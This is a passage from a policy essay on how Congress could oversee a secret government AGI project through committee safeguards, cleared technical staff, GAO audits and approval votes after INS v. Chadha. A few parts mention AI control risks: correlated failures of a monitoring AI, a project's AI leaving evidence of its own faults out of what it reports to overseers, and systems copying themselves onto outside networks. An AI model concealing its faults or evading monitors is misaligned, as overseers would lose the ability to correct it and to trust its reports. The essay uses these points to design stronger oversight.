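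The CIA had also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the Senate's investigators had broken the law, a request the inspector found was based on inaccurate information. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation into the CIA officers. *CIA director apologizes for Senate computer searches* (Dilanian, 2014) reported that Brennan apologised and appointed an accountability board. The board recommended no discipline, partly because the two sides had never agreed on what to do about a suspected security breach on the shared network.

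The committee still published a harsh summary of its report that December, so the search hadn't made it more compliant. But the search did put the investigation at risk. An agency that can see which files investigators open can work out what they suspect, then prepare an answer or remove the evidence. A threat of prosecution could also frighten a staff member into dropping a line of inquiry. An AGI project might have a system that could read everything its overseers typed, at almost no cost.

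The overseers should keep their notes, drafts and messages on computers that Congress owns and runs, in its own secure rooms, even if model weights and raw test records have to stay inside the laboratory. The statute should make it an offence for project employees to monitor what the overseers read in those records, and should require a log of every access to be sent to the committee and the special inspector general. Congress would have to pay for a second secure network, but this would cost little compared with the project.

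### Safeguards and what they cost

Each common proposal for keeping a committee independent deals with a different weakness.

| Safeguard | What it counters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered eight-year terms | Attachment to privileged access | Loss of experience |
| Equal party numbers | A majority hiding decisions it approved | Deadlock |
| Document and subpoena rights for the minority | The project's control of the facts | Some demands made for party advantage |
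| Seats for committees with opposed interests | Members who join because their states gain | Slower agreement |
| Ban on AI shares | Members' personal profit | Fewer willing members |
| Cleared outside critics | The absence of opponents at closed hearings | More people who know the secret |
| Periodic review by a second body | Shared blame for past decisions | Repeated disruption, and more people to admit |

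The radiation dispute offers a rough way to compare them. Holifield had joined the atomic committee in 1946, Pastore in 1952 and Hosmer in 1958, so an eight-year limit would have removed all three before 1970. Their successors might have held the same views, but would have had less reason to defend standards others had approved. The objection to the Senate Intelligence Committee's old limit was the loss of experience, which staggered terms would reduce. If four or five of eighteen members left every two years, about three-quarters would begin each Congress with at least two years' experience.

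Party balance wouldn't have helped in 1970, because Holifield, a liberal Democrat, and Hosmer, a conservative Republican, were close friends who agreed about nuclear power. Minority rights wouldn't have helped either, because they only work if the minority wants to use them. Both safeguards are better suited to a committee whose majority is protecting its own President. There, giving the minority a right to obtain documents is more useful than giving the parties equal seats, because it lets members learn the facts without letting either side block every decision.

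Those rights need a means of enforcement, however. A 1928 law already requires agencies to give information to any seven members of the House's main oversight committee who ask for it. In 2017 the General Services Administration refused such a request about the lease of a government building to the Trump hotel in Washington. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that the members could sue, but they dropped the case before the Supreme Court could hear it, and the Court vacated the ruling. An AGI statute should therefore explicitly allow members to sue and set a short deadline for a closed hearing.

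Opposed interests restrained the atomic committee once, when Democrats from coal-producing areas joined Republicans in the House to narrowly defeat the 1956 bill for six reactors. Those Democrats did not need to understand reactor physics to question whether the country should pay for the reactors. The committee's custom of including members of Armed Services did less to broaden its outlook, since they had their own reasons to want a larger weapons programme. For an AGI project, it would help to include members of the Judiciary committees, who would worry about surveillance, and members of the committees on foreign relations and labour. It would also help to cap the number of members from states that host the project's sites.

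Banning cleared members from owning AI shares is easy and worth doing, but it would not have changed anything in 1970, when members' beliefs mattered more than money. Federal law already forbids members to trade on inside information and makes them disclose their trades, but a cleared member who kept shares in the project's main contractor could still profit from its secret progress. The ban should cover spouses and exempt broad index funds. Many of those funds hold a lot of Nvidia and Microsoft, but without the exemption few members would qualify for the committee.

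A committee that meets in secret may hear only from the project it oversees, so it needs critics with security clearances. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance in secret, normally heard only from the government until Congress changed the law in 2015. Its judges must now keep a list of at least five outsiders who can receive classified material and argue before them. They are supposed to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, but they can decide that an appointment isn't appropriate. An AGI committee should instead be required to admit its critics to every closed hearing on a major step, show them the same records as its members and let them attach a written dissent to its report. The committee members from each party could choose half of the critics, and the statute would have to stop the project from delaying their clearances.

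Kendall's experience suggests that a few critics could be enough, because they need to find only the weakest step in the project's argument. But a committee can hear critics and still ignore them. In January 1970 Ernest Tsivoglou, who had proposed stricter radiation standards for Minnesota, told the atomic committee that no dose appeared to be proven harmless. The next month, Holifield blocked the commission's tighter targets. An AGI committee's critics should therefore be able to send their dissents to someone in Congress outside the committee.

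The best reason for a second body is that its members, not having been briefed earlier, would have no past silence to defend. The Congressional Research Service (2007) lists proposals, some of them old, to give the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's own auditor, clearer authority over the intelligence agencies, particularly the CIA. GAO auditors could review an AGI committee's work every two years, together with two members from each party who had never served on it. They would read the warnings the committee had received and ask what it had done about each one. In 1970, the commissioners who wanted tighter limits had no other committee to ask, so the reviewers should also be able to hear appeals between reviews, from both critics and project officials.

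## Technical staff with security clearances

When a critic calls a safety test unsound and a project official defends it, members of Congress need staff of their own who can judge who is right. POGO's *Congress Must Strengthen National Security Oversight* quotes Jane Harman, once the House Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, as saying that members "have to play 20 questions" with intelligence briefers. A member who doesn't know how engineers test an AI system can't ask the right questions.

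### What the staff would have to do

The basic task of cleared technical staff would be reading evaluation reports. Suppose testers report that a model failed all 30 attempts to break into a protected network. A model with a true success rate of 9% would still have about a 6% chance of failing 30 times in a row, and an attacker could run it thousands of times. A statistician would ask for more attempts, and an engineer would ask how long each one lasted, what tools the model had, and whether the testers had used a version trained to refuse such requests.

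A missing test is harder to spot because nothing in the report shows that it is missing. The project might test whether one copy of a model can carry out an attack, but never whether a hundred copies can do it together. The staff should therefore write down the tests they expect before they read the report.

Cleared technical staff would also have to question the project's safety cases. A safety case might rely on two safeguards, a block on outside connections and a second AI that monitors the main one. If each safeguard fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. But if whatever defeats the first always defeats the second, both fail once in 100 times. The staff would need to ask what evidence the project has that the failures are independent.

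Finally, the committee should be able to commission its own tests, which requires people who can design them and computing time inside the laboratory. A team of twenty could cover this work:

| Posts | Main work | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | Read test records, rerun tests and design new ones | 6 |
| Safety engineers, perhaps from aviation or nuclear power | Question safety cases | 3 |
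| Cybersecurity specialists | Judge hacking tests and the protection of the weights | 3 |
| Statisticians | Check samples and experimental design | 2 |
| Weapons scientists | Judge tests of biological, chemical and nuclear knowledge | 2 |
| Computing and budget analysts | Compare chips, training runs and spending | 2 |
| Lawyers | Handle disputes over access | 2 |

Twelve full reports a year, each taking four people three weeks, would require 144 person-weeks. Four safety cases at 20 person-weeks each would add 80, and two rounds of the committee's own tests, each taking six people ten weeks, would add 120. The total of 344 person-weeks is a year's work for about eight people, but no eight people would have all the skills required, and several notices might arrive at once. At $300,000 a person, including benefits, a team of twenty would cost $6 million a year, excluding computing.

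### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had a much larger scientific staff. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office began with $2 million and 42 staff in fiscal 1974, and its budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. The law limited the office to 143 employees for its last decade, but it also relied heavily on contractors. It produced about 750 reports and papers. Its board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, and could issue subpoenas.

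The office also worked on secret subjects. In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist with access to classified information who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote a paper for it on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. He concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide policy. The Pentagon's missile-defence organisation asked the office to withdraw the paper, but outside reviewers supported Carter and it stayed in print. In a later study, the office warned that the system's software might fail catastrophically in its first real battle. Congress received the classified version in 1987, but a dispute over secrecy delayed the public one until 1988. These studies are good evidence that specialists working for Congress can contradict the officials running a secret programme.

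In 1995 a new Republican majority ended the office's funding. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes this to a political pledge to cut the legislative branch's staff. The saving was small. AIP (1995) put the office's budget at $22 million, less than 1% of the $2.4 billion legislative appropriation. Critics also complained that the office was slow, that some of its reports were biased, and that it duplicated other agencies' work and served only a narrow group in Congress. Slowness would be the most serious of these faults in overseeing an AGI project, because the office's full assessments often took more than a year, and a project might train several new models in that time.

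Congress never repealed the statute that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so an appropriation could revive the office. The House approved $6.0 million to do so in 2019, but the final act left the money out. The statute would also need changes. It bars the office from operating laboratories or test facilities, which might stop it from testing an AI system itself. It also allows an assessment only if a committee chair or the office's board requests one, or if the director starts one after consulting the board. The law should be changed so that an urgent notice from an AGI project starts a review without any such request.

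### Auditors whom intelligence agencies can turn away

GAO, Congress's auditor, has taken over much of this work. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team of 49 people. The team had 116 by 2021, according to GAO (2022), and GAO projected 175 for 2025, including 41 PhDs. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports more than 90 technical consultations for Congress in 2024. But little of the team's published work resembles testing a powerful AI model. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, lists 44 assessments finished or under way since 2019. Eight have AI in their titles and cover subjects such as drug development and medical diagnosis. None of the titles mentions tests for dangerous abilities.

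McClanahan's (2024) *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* says that more GAO employees hold top-level intelligence clearances than the two intelligence committees employ in total. McClanahan, a lawyer who wants Congress to confirm GAO's powers, also describes how agencies have denied those employees access. In 1988 the Justice Department concluded that oversight by the intelligence committees was the "exclusive means" for Congress to obtain confidential intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence* explains that GAO can't compel agencies to disclose such information. The CIA has generally refused to cooperate with GAO, while the Pentagon's intelligence agencies have been somewhat more forthcoming.

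Congress tried to settle the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) access to intelligence information in 2010, but the White House threatened a veto. The compromise, now in the U.S. Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States*, left the rules to the director of national intelligence, who need only consult GAO's head. The director's office issued them as *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), which directs agencies to cooperate and forbids blanket refusals, but generally bars GAO from auditing "core" work, including intelligence collection, analysis, counterintelligence and funding. Each agency's head decides what to release to GAO.

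McClanahan quotes a CIA rule under which the agency sends any material it withholds from Government Accountability Office auditors directly to the intelligence committee, even if the committee sent those auditors. A similar rule in an AGI project could leave legislators with thousands of pages of test records but without the specialists they had asked to read them.

The 2011 directive covers only intelligence agencies, so GAO would have a stronger claim to the records of an Energy Department laboratory than to those of an intelligence agency. But if the National Security Agency guarded or used the system, officials might call the system's records intelligence. A statute should name GAO among the bodies entitled to the project's records, whichever agency holds them.

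GAO's independence is also in dispute. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* reports that on 1 December 2026 a Senate committee voted 8–7 along party lines to advance Ueland, a senior White House budget official, to head GAO for a 15-year term. By law a ten-member congressional commission recommends candidates, but Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, said the commission had never met. WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* reports that Ueland denied he would be "a plant, a stooge, a lackey". *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was keeping the nomination out of a group vote.

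Whoever leads GAO will probably have fewer staff. Brown, its acting head, asked for $860 million for fiscal 2027, which would support 3,210 staff, about 10% fewer than in late 2024. Roll Call (2026) noted that House members had tried and failed to cut GAO's funding sharply the year before.

### Who may hold a clearance, and who can refuse entry

Most House members can't bring a personal aide to the most sensitive briefings. Intelligence about sources, methods and analysis usually falls under Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which requires approval beyond an ordinary Top Secret clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) states that each representative may have two cleared personal aides, but neither may hold SCI access. The ban also covers aides shared with a committee. Full-time committee employees may have SCI access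 if the chair requests it, so a member who distrusts the chair may have nobody to consult.

In April 2019, 284 Senate employees had SCI clearances, but only 37 senators had an aide with one, according to POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*. In November 2021, Chuck Schumer announced looser rules that let every senator choose one personal aide to apply for an SCI clearance (First Branch Forecast, *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance*, 2021). The Congressional Research Service's 2026 account doesn't mention this change and still relies on the Senate's 2020 security manual.

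Cost is a poor reason for the House to refuse each member an aide with a clearance. POGO's testimony puts a new clearance at around $5,000, most of which the CIA pays. The three House committees POGO wanted to help, Intelligence, Armed Services and the defense panel of Appropriations, have fewer than 100 members, so clearing one aide for each member would cost under $500,000. Clearing one for each of the 435 representatives would cost about $2.2 million. These figures exclude salaries, renewals and secure rooms.

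A cleared aide must still show a need to know the particular secret, and POGO's primer describes a standing disagreement over who judges that need. Congress's rules let the legislative office decide, while the executive branch says the decision belongs to the agency that produced the information. The agency can usually prevail because it has the documents. Aides need separate approvals for special access programs and the Energy Department's nuclear secrets.

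Clearing more personal aides would help members follow ordinary intelligence about foreign AI, but it wouldn't give anyone access to a secret American project. A statute could provide that access by letting a committee's chair and senior minority member jointly certify that a specialist needs it. The project could object only within 14 days and only with evidence that the specialist was a security risk. If it objected, the committee could name a replacement at once. Courts would be reluctant to overrule the executive on an individual clearance, so Congress should forbid spending to give the AI system wider access until an agreed minimum number of congressional specialists had access to the project.

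Congress would also need to recruit early because House staff can't receive interim clearances and a full investigation can take months. The committees could shorten the wait by hiring people who already hold clearances from weapons laboratories or intelligence agencies, but a team drawn only from those places would be too close to the people it oversees.

### Four ways to staff the work

| Model | Best feature | Main weakness |
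|---|---|---|
| Committee employees | They answer directly to legislators | A chair can choose or dismiss them for political reasons |
| A restored Office of Technology Assessment | It would serve both parties and both chambers | It needs money, new powers and faster methods |
| GAO auditors | Many already have clearances and secure rooms | Agencies resist them, and few have tested advanced AI |
| Specialists lent by a government testing body | They have recent experience with powerful models | Their careers depend on the executive |

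The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, is the agency most likely to lend technical staff to Congress. Its staff could start useful work soonest, and Senate rules already let each senator host one cleared fellow from an executive agency. But a tester who expected to return to the Commerce Department might hesitate to embarrass the administration, and might also be reviewing colleagues' work if the center had helped design the project's tests.

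Combining the staffing models would be safer than relying on any one of them. Of the twenty posts, twelve could go to permanent employees of a small technical office. Its board, like the old office's, would have equal numbers from each party and chamber, so neither party could dismiss the staff alone. Five posts could go to GAO auditors, who would trace money, contracts and records. The last three could go to borrowed testers, each serving no more than a year. They would train the others and run unfamiliar equipment but would not sign the office's conclusions. The same team could serve one joint committee or several separate ones, because its members would work from the same records.

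### Pay, shares and former employers

Top salaries for congressional staff are a little over $200,000, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, often partly in shares. Congress is unlikely to match that, but it could create a higher salary scale for about six engineers, whose extra pay would be small compared with the project's budget. It could also offer two- or three-year terms for people who want to serve without leaving their field for good. Universities and safety-critical industries would be better sources than AI companies for the other posts.

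Engineers who have trained the largest models come mostly from a few companies, and if a consortium runs the project, those companies might be building the AGI. A rule against reviewing a former employer's work might then exclude every qualified applicant. Applicants should have to sell all their shares in AI companies, including unvested shares, to join the staff. Each review should also be signed by at least one person who has never worked for the company concerned.

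The prospect of a future job is harder to deal with, because an engineer who hopes to join a company next year may review it less strictly now. The statute could bar staff from working for any of the project's contractors for a year after they leave. With a longer ban, the harm from deterring good applicants might outweigh the benefit of preventing lenient reviews. Congress could reduce the hardship by paying former staff part of their salary during that year.

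### Using the project's own AI

Twenty people can't read every log from a large AI laboratory, so they would want AI systems to help. Brown testified that GAO already plans to use more AI in its audits. The project would probably have the most capable system available and might offer it to the committee. If the committee accepted, the project could influence what its overseers notice. Project officials could change the system's instructions, or the system might leave out evidence of its own faults. Officials could also read the staff's questions if the system recorded them.

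The staff could test such a system by planting 40 errors in copies of old records. If it found only 20, they would know not to rely on it. Finding all 40 would show that it could find errors of that kind, but it might still conceal others that mattered more to its builders.

A better choice would be a model from a developer outside the project, preferably one with published weights that Congress could run on its own secure computers. Even if it were much weaker than the system under review, it could search logs, match dates and flag missing files. Two models from different developers would be better still, although they might miss the same things if they were trained similarly. An engineer should check anything the models flagged and read a random sample of what they didn't flag. The staff could use the project's system for a second search on an isolated copy of the records, but no finding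 that the project was safe should depend on its answers.

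## How Congress can approve or block a single decision after INS v. Chadha

When technical staff conclude that a planned step is unsafe, members of Congress need a lawful way to stop it. They could cut off the whole project's money, but members who want the project to continue would hesitate to do that. Congress would more often want to control one of four decisions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
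- letting the system carry out AI research without human supervision;
- connecting it to weapons or to outside computer networks;
- using it at home against citizens, for example to monitor them or choose whom to arrest.

A legal device that suits one of the project's decisions may be useless for another. Officials have to plan a large training run months ahead to obtain chips and electricity, but they could remove human supervision in an afternoon. Engineers can halt a training run partway through, but they may be unable to recall a system that has copied itself onto outside networks.

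### The legislative veto and the case that ended it

For half a century Congress controlled individual decisions with the legislative veto. A statute gave an official a power but let both houses, one house or a single committee cancel a particular use of it without the President's signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) traces the veto to a 1932 law that let either house reject President Herbert Hoover's plans to reorganise the government. Hoover had offered this check in return for the power to draw up the plans. Franklin Roosevelt accepted similar bargains during the Second World War, although he privately thought at least one was unconstitutional.

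The case that ended the practice concerned Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student born in Kenya who held a British passport and stayed in the United States after his visa expired in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation because he was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. The law let either house overrule such a decision. In December 1975, three days before its deadline, the House did so for Chadha and five others on a list of 340 people. Members had no printed copy of the resolution, held no debate and recorded no vote.

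In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House had acted unconstitutionally when it passed a resolution overriding the Attorney General's decision to suspend a deportation. The resolution was a legislative act because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, so both houses had to pass it and present it to the President to sign or veto. The Constitution lets one house act alone in only a few matters, such as impeachment and the Senate's votes on appointments and treaties. Once Congress had given the Attorney General the power to suspend deportations, it had to accept his decisions until it changed the law.

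In his dissent, Justice Byron White counted nearly 200 statutes with legislative vetoes, including laws on arms sales, national emergencies, war powers and nuclear exports. He argued that without the veto, Congress must either write impossibly detailed laws or hand over its power with no check. Congress would face the same problem with AGI, since nobody can list in advance every use that a legislature might want to forbid. But White also said that a legislative check on an "inherently executive function", such as starting a prosecution, would raise a different question, so even his reasoning might not have supported a congressional veto over the use of an AI system in battle.

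A single house of Congress can't hold a binding veto, so a committee of that house can't either. Congress tried to get around this in 1986 by giving a board of nine of its members, supposedly acting as private individuals, a veto over the authority that runs Washington's airports. The Supreme Court struck that down in 1991. Congress then limited the board to making recommendations and delaying decisions while Congress considered them, and an appeals court struck that down too. A panel of legislators with power to delay an AGI project's decisions would probably fail for the same reason.

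A delay that Congress doesn't control has a better chance of surviving in court. Under a 1984 law, a company that loses a government contract can protest to the head of GAO, Congress's auditor, and the protest normally pauses the contract. Two appeals courts upheld the law, partly because the pause is limited and the agency can override it for urgent reasons. A later court also stressed that an outsider, not Congress, starts the pause. The model clause's pause in training, which starts when a tester records a suspicion, would resemble the contract law more than the airport board. The clause would be safer still if the President could override the pause by sending Congress a signed statement of urgent reasons.

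Congress kept writing legislative vetoes after 1983, and one survey found nearly 1,000 new ones by the end of 2013. Agencies sometimes obey these vetoes to stay on good terms with the committees that fund them, but courts won't enforce them. A veto can also backfire, because courts usually strike it out and leave the rest of the law standing. If a statute let officials connect an AGI to weapons "unless the joint committee objects", a court might remove the committee's power to object and still let officials make the connection. Any law with a check of doubtful constitutionality should therefore state that the permission ends if a court strikes down the check.

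### Disapproval, approval and the votes each requires

The usual substitute for the legislative veto is a joint resolution of disapproval. Under this procedure, the executive may act unless Congress passes a law forbidding it, and the President can veto that law. If a joint resolution of approval is required instead, the executive may not act until Congress passes a law allowing it, which the President has no reason to veto because it grants his own request.

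Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each house. If everyone votes, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain the veto. Under an approval rule, 218 representatives or 51 senators can block the President's decision by voting no, and 50 senators are enough if the Vice President doesn't break the tie in its favour. Opponents can also block the decision without a vote if their leaders can keep the resolution off the floor.

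Suppose that in the Congress that meets in January 2027 every Democrat opposed a step and every Republican supported it. With at least 56 senators and 259 representatives, the Democrats could pass a disapproval, but they would be 11 senators and about 30 representatives short of overriding a veto. Under an approval rule, they could stop the step in either house. To win approval, the President would need six Democratic senators and the Vice President's tie-breaking vote in the Senate, and more than 40 Democrats in the House. An approval rule would make it much easier to stop a dangerous step, but also a safe one for party reasons.

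Requiring approval would also take up Congress's time. In 1948 Congress required both houses to approve every suspended deportation, and within a year the House Judiciary Committee called the system unworkable. That is a good reason not to require approval for routine decisions. But an AGI project might need only four or five approvals a year, far fewer than the hundreds of deportation cases officials had to submit.

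To make an approval requirement fair to the President, Congress should guarantee a vote on the decision. Expedited procedures can fix the text of the resolution, require someone to introduce it, take it away from a committee that misses a deadline, and limit debate and amendments. Without these rules, 41 senators could block approval by refusing to end debate. But each house can change the rules at any time, so they cannot fully guarantee a vote.

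An approval rule could also be challenged under Chadha. The proposed REINS Act would require Congress to approve major regulations before they took effect. Critics say this amounts to a one-house veto, because either house could block a regulation by doing nothing. Supporters answer that Congress would simply be declining to pass a law. Courts haven't ruled on this, but the Congressional Research Service suggests that an approval rule is safest when the executive is only proposing an action and has no existing power to take it. An AGI statute should therefore first withdraw any authority to take the listed steps, including authority that officials might find in a broad research budget, and then let Congress grant it one step at a time.

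### Waiting periods, money, sunsets and committee clearance

Under a report-and-wait rule, officials notify Congress of a planned step and then wait a set period before taking it. The Court approved such rules in *Chadha*. Their usefulness depends on how the law counts the days. The 30-day clock for arms sales runs even when Congress is away (Congressional Research Service, 2007), so the waiting period for a notice sent on 1 August could end before members returned in September.

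The President can also use up much of the waiting period, because he has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. To make him decide within a 30-day waiting period, Congress would have to pass its resolution by about day 18. Some laws extend the period while he considers the resolution, and again after a veto so that Congress can attempt an override. Courts haven't settled whether Congress may lengthen a waiting period by its own votes. Counting only days when Congress is in session is simpler and appears to raise no constitutional problem, but a long recess could then delay an urgent step for weeks.

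Congress can attach conditions to money more freely. In 1984 it barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money to support the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. White House aides kept supplying the rebels by using foreign donations and profits from the secret arms sales to Iran, which is another reason for an AGI spending ban to cover money from outside the government. Government officials who knowingly spend money in violation of such a ban can face criminal penalties under the Antideficiency Act. Those penalties might deter an engineer or budget officer more than a lawsuit from Congress would deter a President.

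A partial hold, which appropriators call a "fence", is easier to pass than a complete ban. In December 2025 the defense authorization act withheld a quarter of the travel budget for Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave the Armed Services committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. A similar hold on an AGI project might release money for security and testing immediately but withhold money for the next training run until Congress had the test records.

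With a sunset, Congress limits how long a power lasts instead of reviewing each use of it. In *Chadha*, the Court listed such time limits among the lawful means of control. They are particularly useful for AI because a new invention can turn an old power into something Congress never intended, a point the Congressional Research Service makes about technology in general. Sunsets also require the President to win a vote in Congress to keep the power. But a sunset can't stop a dangerous step that officials take a week after Congress renews their authority.

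Committees also keep some influence over spending through informal agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* (2005) describes how agencies still seek approval from committees before moving certain funds within an account. NASA's experience shows why agencies cooperate. In 1984, President Reagan said his administration would ignore a requirement that committees approve NASA spending above certain limits. House appropriators responded by proposing to repeal both the approval requirement and NASA's permission to exceed the limits. NASA's administrator then offered to keep seeking the committees' approval informally, because he needed the flexibility to exceed the limits.

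An agency keeps such an agreement only as long as it fears the committee. In March 2019 the Pentagon moved $1 billion towards barriers on the Mexican border without the customary committee approval, even after Adam Smith, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, objected. A President determined to finish an AGI quickly might do the same and accept a smaller budget the following year.

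### What happened when Congress tried to stop arms sales

Arms sales are the longest test of these rules. The President must normally give Congress 30 days' notice of a large sale to a foreign government, which for major equipment means $14 million or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). From 1974, both houses could block a sale by concurrent resolution. In 1986, after *Chadha*, Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution.

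The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* (2022) counted 274 resolutions against sales since 1974, none of which had blocked a sale. Of these, 172 were concurrent resolutions, which the President can't veto. Only one of the 172 reached a vote in both chambers, in 1981, when the House voted 301 to 111 against selling AWACS radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia but the Senate supported the sale 52 to 48. Losing the legislative veto explains only part of Congress's weakness, since Congress had hardly used it. The count leaves out sales that administrations dropped or changed after private objections. In 1985 a joint resolution did become law and led Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan.

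In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for 22 arms deals, mostly with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Majorities in both houses passed three resolutions of disapproval, Trump vetoed all three in July, and the Senate fell at least eleven votes short of overriding each veto. The administration used the emergency exception again early in the 2026 conflict with Iran, according to Newsmax's *Many Senate Dems Join GOP Backing of Israel Military Sales* (2026). An administration could just as easily avoid an AGI statute with an equally broad exception.

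Opposition to arms sales to Israel has since grown but has not stopped any. Bernard reports in *Nearly all Senate Democrats vote to block Israel arms sales* that resolutions to block sales won 15 votes in April 2025 and at most 27 that July. On 15 April 2026, 40 senators voted to advance a resolution against a sale of bulldozers and 36 voted to advance one against a sale of bombs, but both failed. Giroti (2026) proposes in *Made in the U.S.A* to require a joint resolution of approval for arms exports instead.

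### Votes to end national emergencies

The rules for ending national emergencies changed in a similar way. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let the two houses end an emergency by concurrent resolution, but in 1985 Congress replaced that with a joint resolution. In February 2019, after Congress had refused most of the money he wanted for the border wall, Trump declared an emergency so that he could use military construction money for it. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of an override. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn, and he vetoed that too.

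A disapproval can still succeed when the President chooses not to veto it. In April 2023 President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency, though his administration opposed it. He had already planned to end the emergency the following month, so this is weak evidence that Congress could stop something a President cared about.

Leaders can also prevent a vote. In March 2025 House Republicans adopted a rule that no remaining day of the year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions ending the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, so the deadline for a vote would not arrive. The Senate voted 51 to 48 in April to end that emergency, but the House didn't have to take up the resolution. A majority loyal to the President could use the same kind of rule to avoid voting on an AGI project. This would help him if Congress had to vote to block his decision, but if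 he needed Congress's approval, he would lose permission to proceed.

The table compares what happened in four cases with what the same votes would have meant if Congress had needed to approve the decision.

| Decision | Votes to stop it | Result | Result under an approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar aircraft for Saudi Arabia, 1981 | House 301–111, Senate 48–52 | Sale allowed | House blocks it |
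| Arms for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, 2019 | House up to 238–190, Senate up to 53–45 | Veto | Either house blocks it |
| Border emergency, February 2019 | House 245–182, Senate 59–41 | Veto | Either house blocks it |
| Bulldozers for Israel, April 2026 | Senate 40–59 | Resolution stopped | Senate approves the sale |

The comparison probably overstates the difference. A member who expects a veto risks little by opposing a decision, and some members would vote differently if their votes could stop it.

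### Voting on something members can't discuss openly

Arms sales also show how Congress can vote on partly secret matters. A public notice required by the U.S. Code and delivered in July 2026 described flight tests for Polish fighter jets and stated that some of the equipment was classified up to Secret. When an arms notice has a classified annex, any senator can read the annex in the Foreign Relations Committee's office. The resolutions needn't reveal much, and several from 1976 identify a sale partly by the number of its notice. A resolution on an AGI project could likewise approve "the action described in notice 12", with the details in an annex that every member could read.

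Members can debate the annex in a closed session. In the Senate, a senator can force one if another seconds the motion. Harry Reid did this in November 2005 to demand progress on an inquiry into prewar intelligence about Iraq. The House needs a majority vote to close a session and has rarely done so. It held a closed session in July 1983 to discuss covert aid to the Contras, and nine days later voted publicly, by 228 to 195, to end the aid. By then newspapers had reported much about the operation, so the vote didn't reveal its existence.

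Congress would find it harder to vote on a project whose existence was secret, but there is a precedent. In January 1811 it met behind closed doors and passed a law allowing President Madison to take possession of East Florida in certain circumstances. It didn't publish the law until 1818. The Constitution lets each house keep parts of its journal secret, so each could record its members' votes and release them later. Congress could also put the approval in the classified annex to a defense bill, but members would then be voting on thousands of other items too.

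A vote by both chambers would mean telling up to 535 legislators. In the earlier example of 5,000 project workers, adding 535 equally careful legislators raises the yearly risk of a leak from 39% to about 42.5%. If each legislator were ten times as likely to leak as a worker, the risk would be about 64%. A risk that high is serious if the project's existence is the secret, but much less so if the public already knows about the project and members are protecting only a test result.

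In the House vote on Chadha, members relied on a statement from the subcommittee's chairman, who, according to the Congressional Research Service, obscured the fact that they were overruling the Attorney General. Most members voting on a secret AI system would know as little about what they were deciding. Each should therefore have time to read the annex and question the technical staff, and should receive any written dissent from the project's safety board. A short summary without technical secrets would probably help them more than the raw test records, which few members would open.

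### Does an approval rule invade the commander-in-chief power?

Supporters of executive control would say that a President can't command the armed forces if he must wait for a vote before using a weapon. The objection is strong when an attack is under way. Suppose an AGI could defend military networks against a cyberattack that was already spreading. A law requiring both houses to vote before the President connected it would interfere with how he conducts the defence, and he would probably ignore it.

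The objection is much weaker against a rule about training a model, because building a weapon is different from commanding troops. Congress has also used an approval rule for a nuclear missile. It withheld $1.5 billion for 21 MX missiles until both houses had voted in favour, and in March 1985 the House released the money by votes of 219 to 213 and 217 to 210. Reagan lobbied for those votes and didn't claim that he could buy the missiles without them.

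Congress has also restricted how the armed forces operate. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship on its way from a French port, because Congress had authorised seizures only of ships sailing to French ports. The President's instructions had allowed the seizure, but they didn't protect the captain. In the steel seizure case, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Neither opinion settles whether Congress could require a vote before each military use of an AGI, but they suggest that a rule written in advance for a whole class of connections would be easier to defend than a vote on a particular operation.

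Courts often avoid such disputes, so members shouldn't count on a judge to stop a President in time. Congress could authorise either house to sue, but the house would have to show a concrete injury. A spending ban gives lower-level officials a personal reason to refuse. It also uses Congress's clearest constitutional power, although a President could argue that Congress was using money to take over his command.

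### A device for each decision

| Decision | Device | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training run above a threshold | Joint resolution of approval, with a guaranteed vote | Each approval covers runs up to a new ceiling |
| Unsupervised AI research | Joint resolution of approval that expires after six months | Supervised research continues |
| Narrow connection to an outside network | Thirty-day wait, with a guaranteed vote to disapprove or approve early | Urgent work to secure the system |
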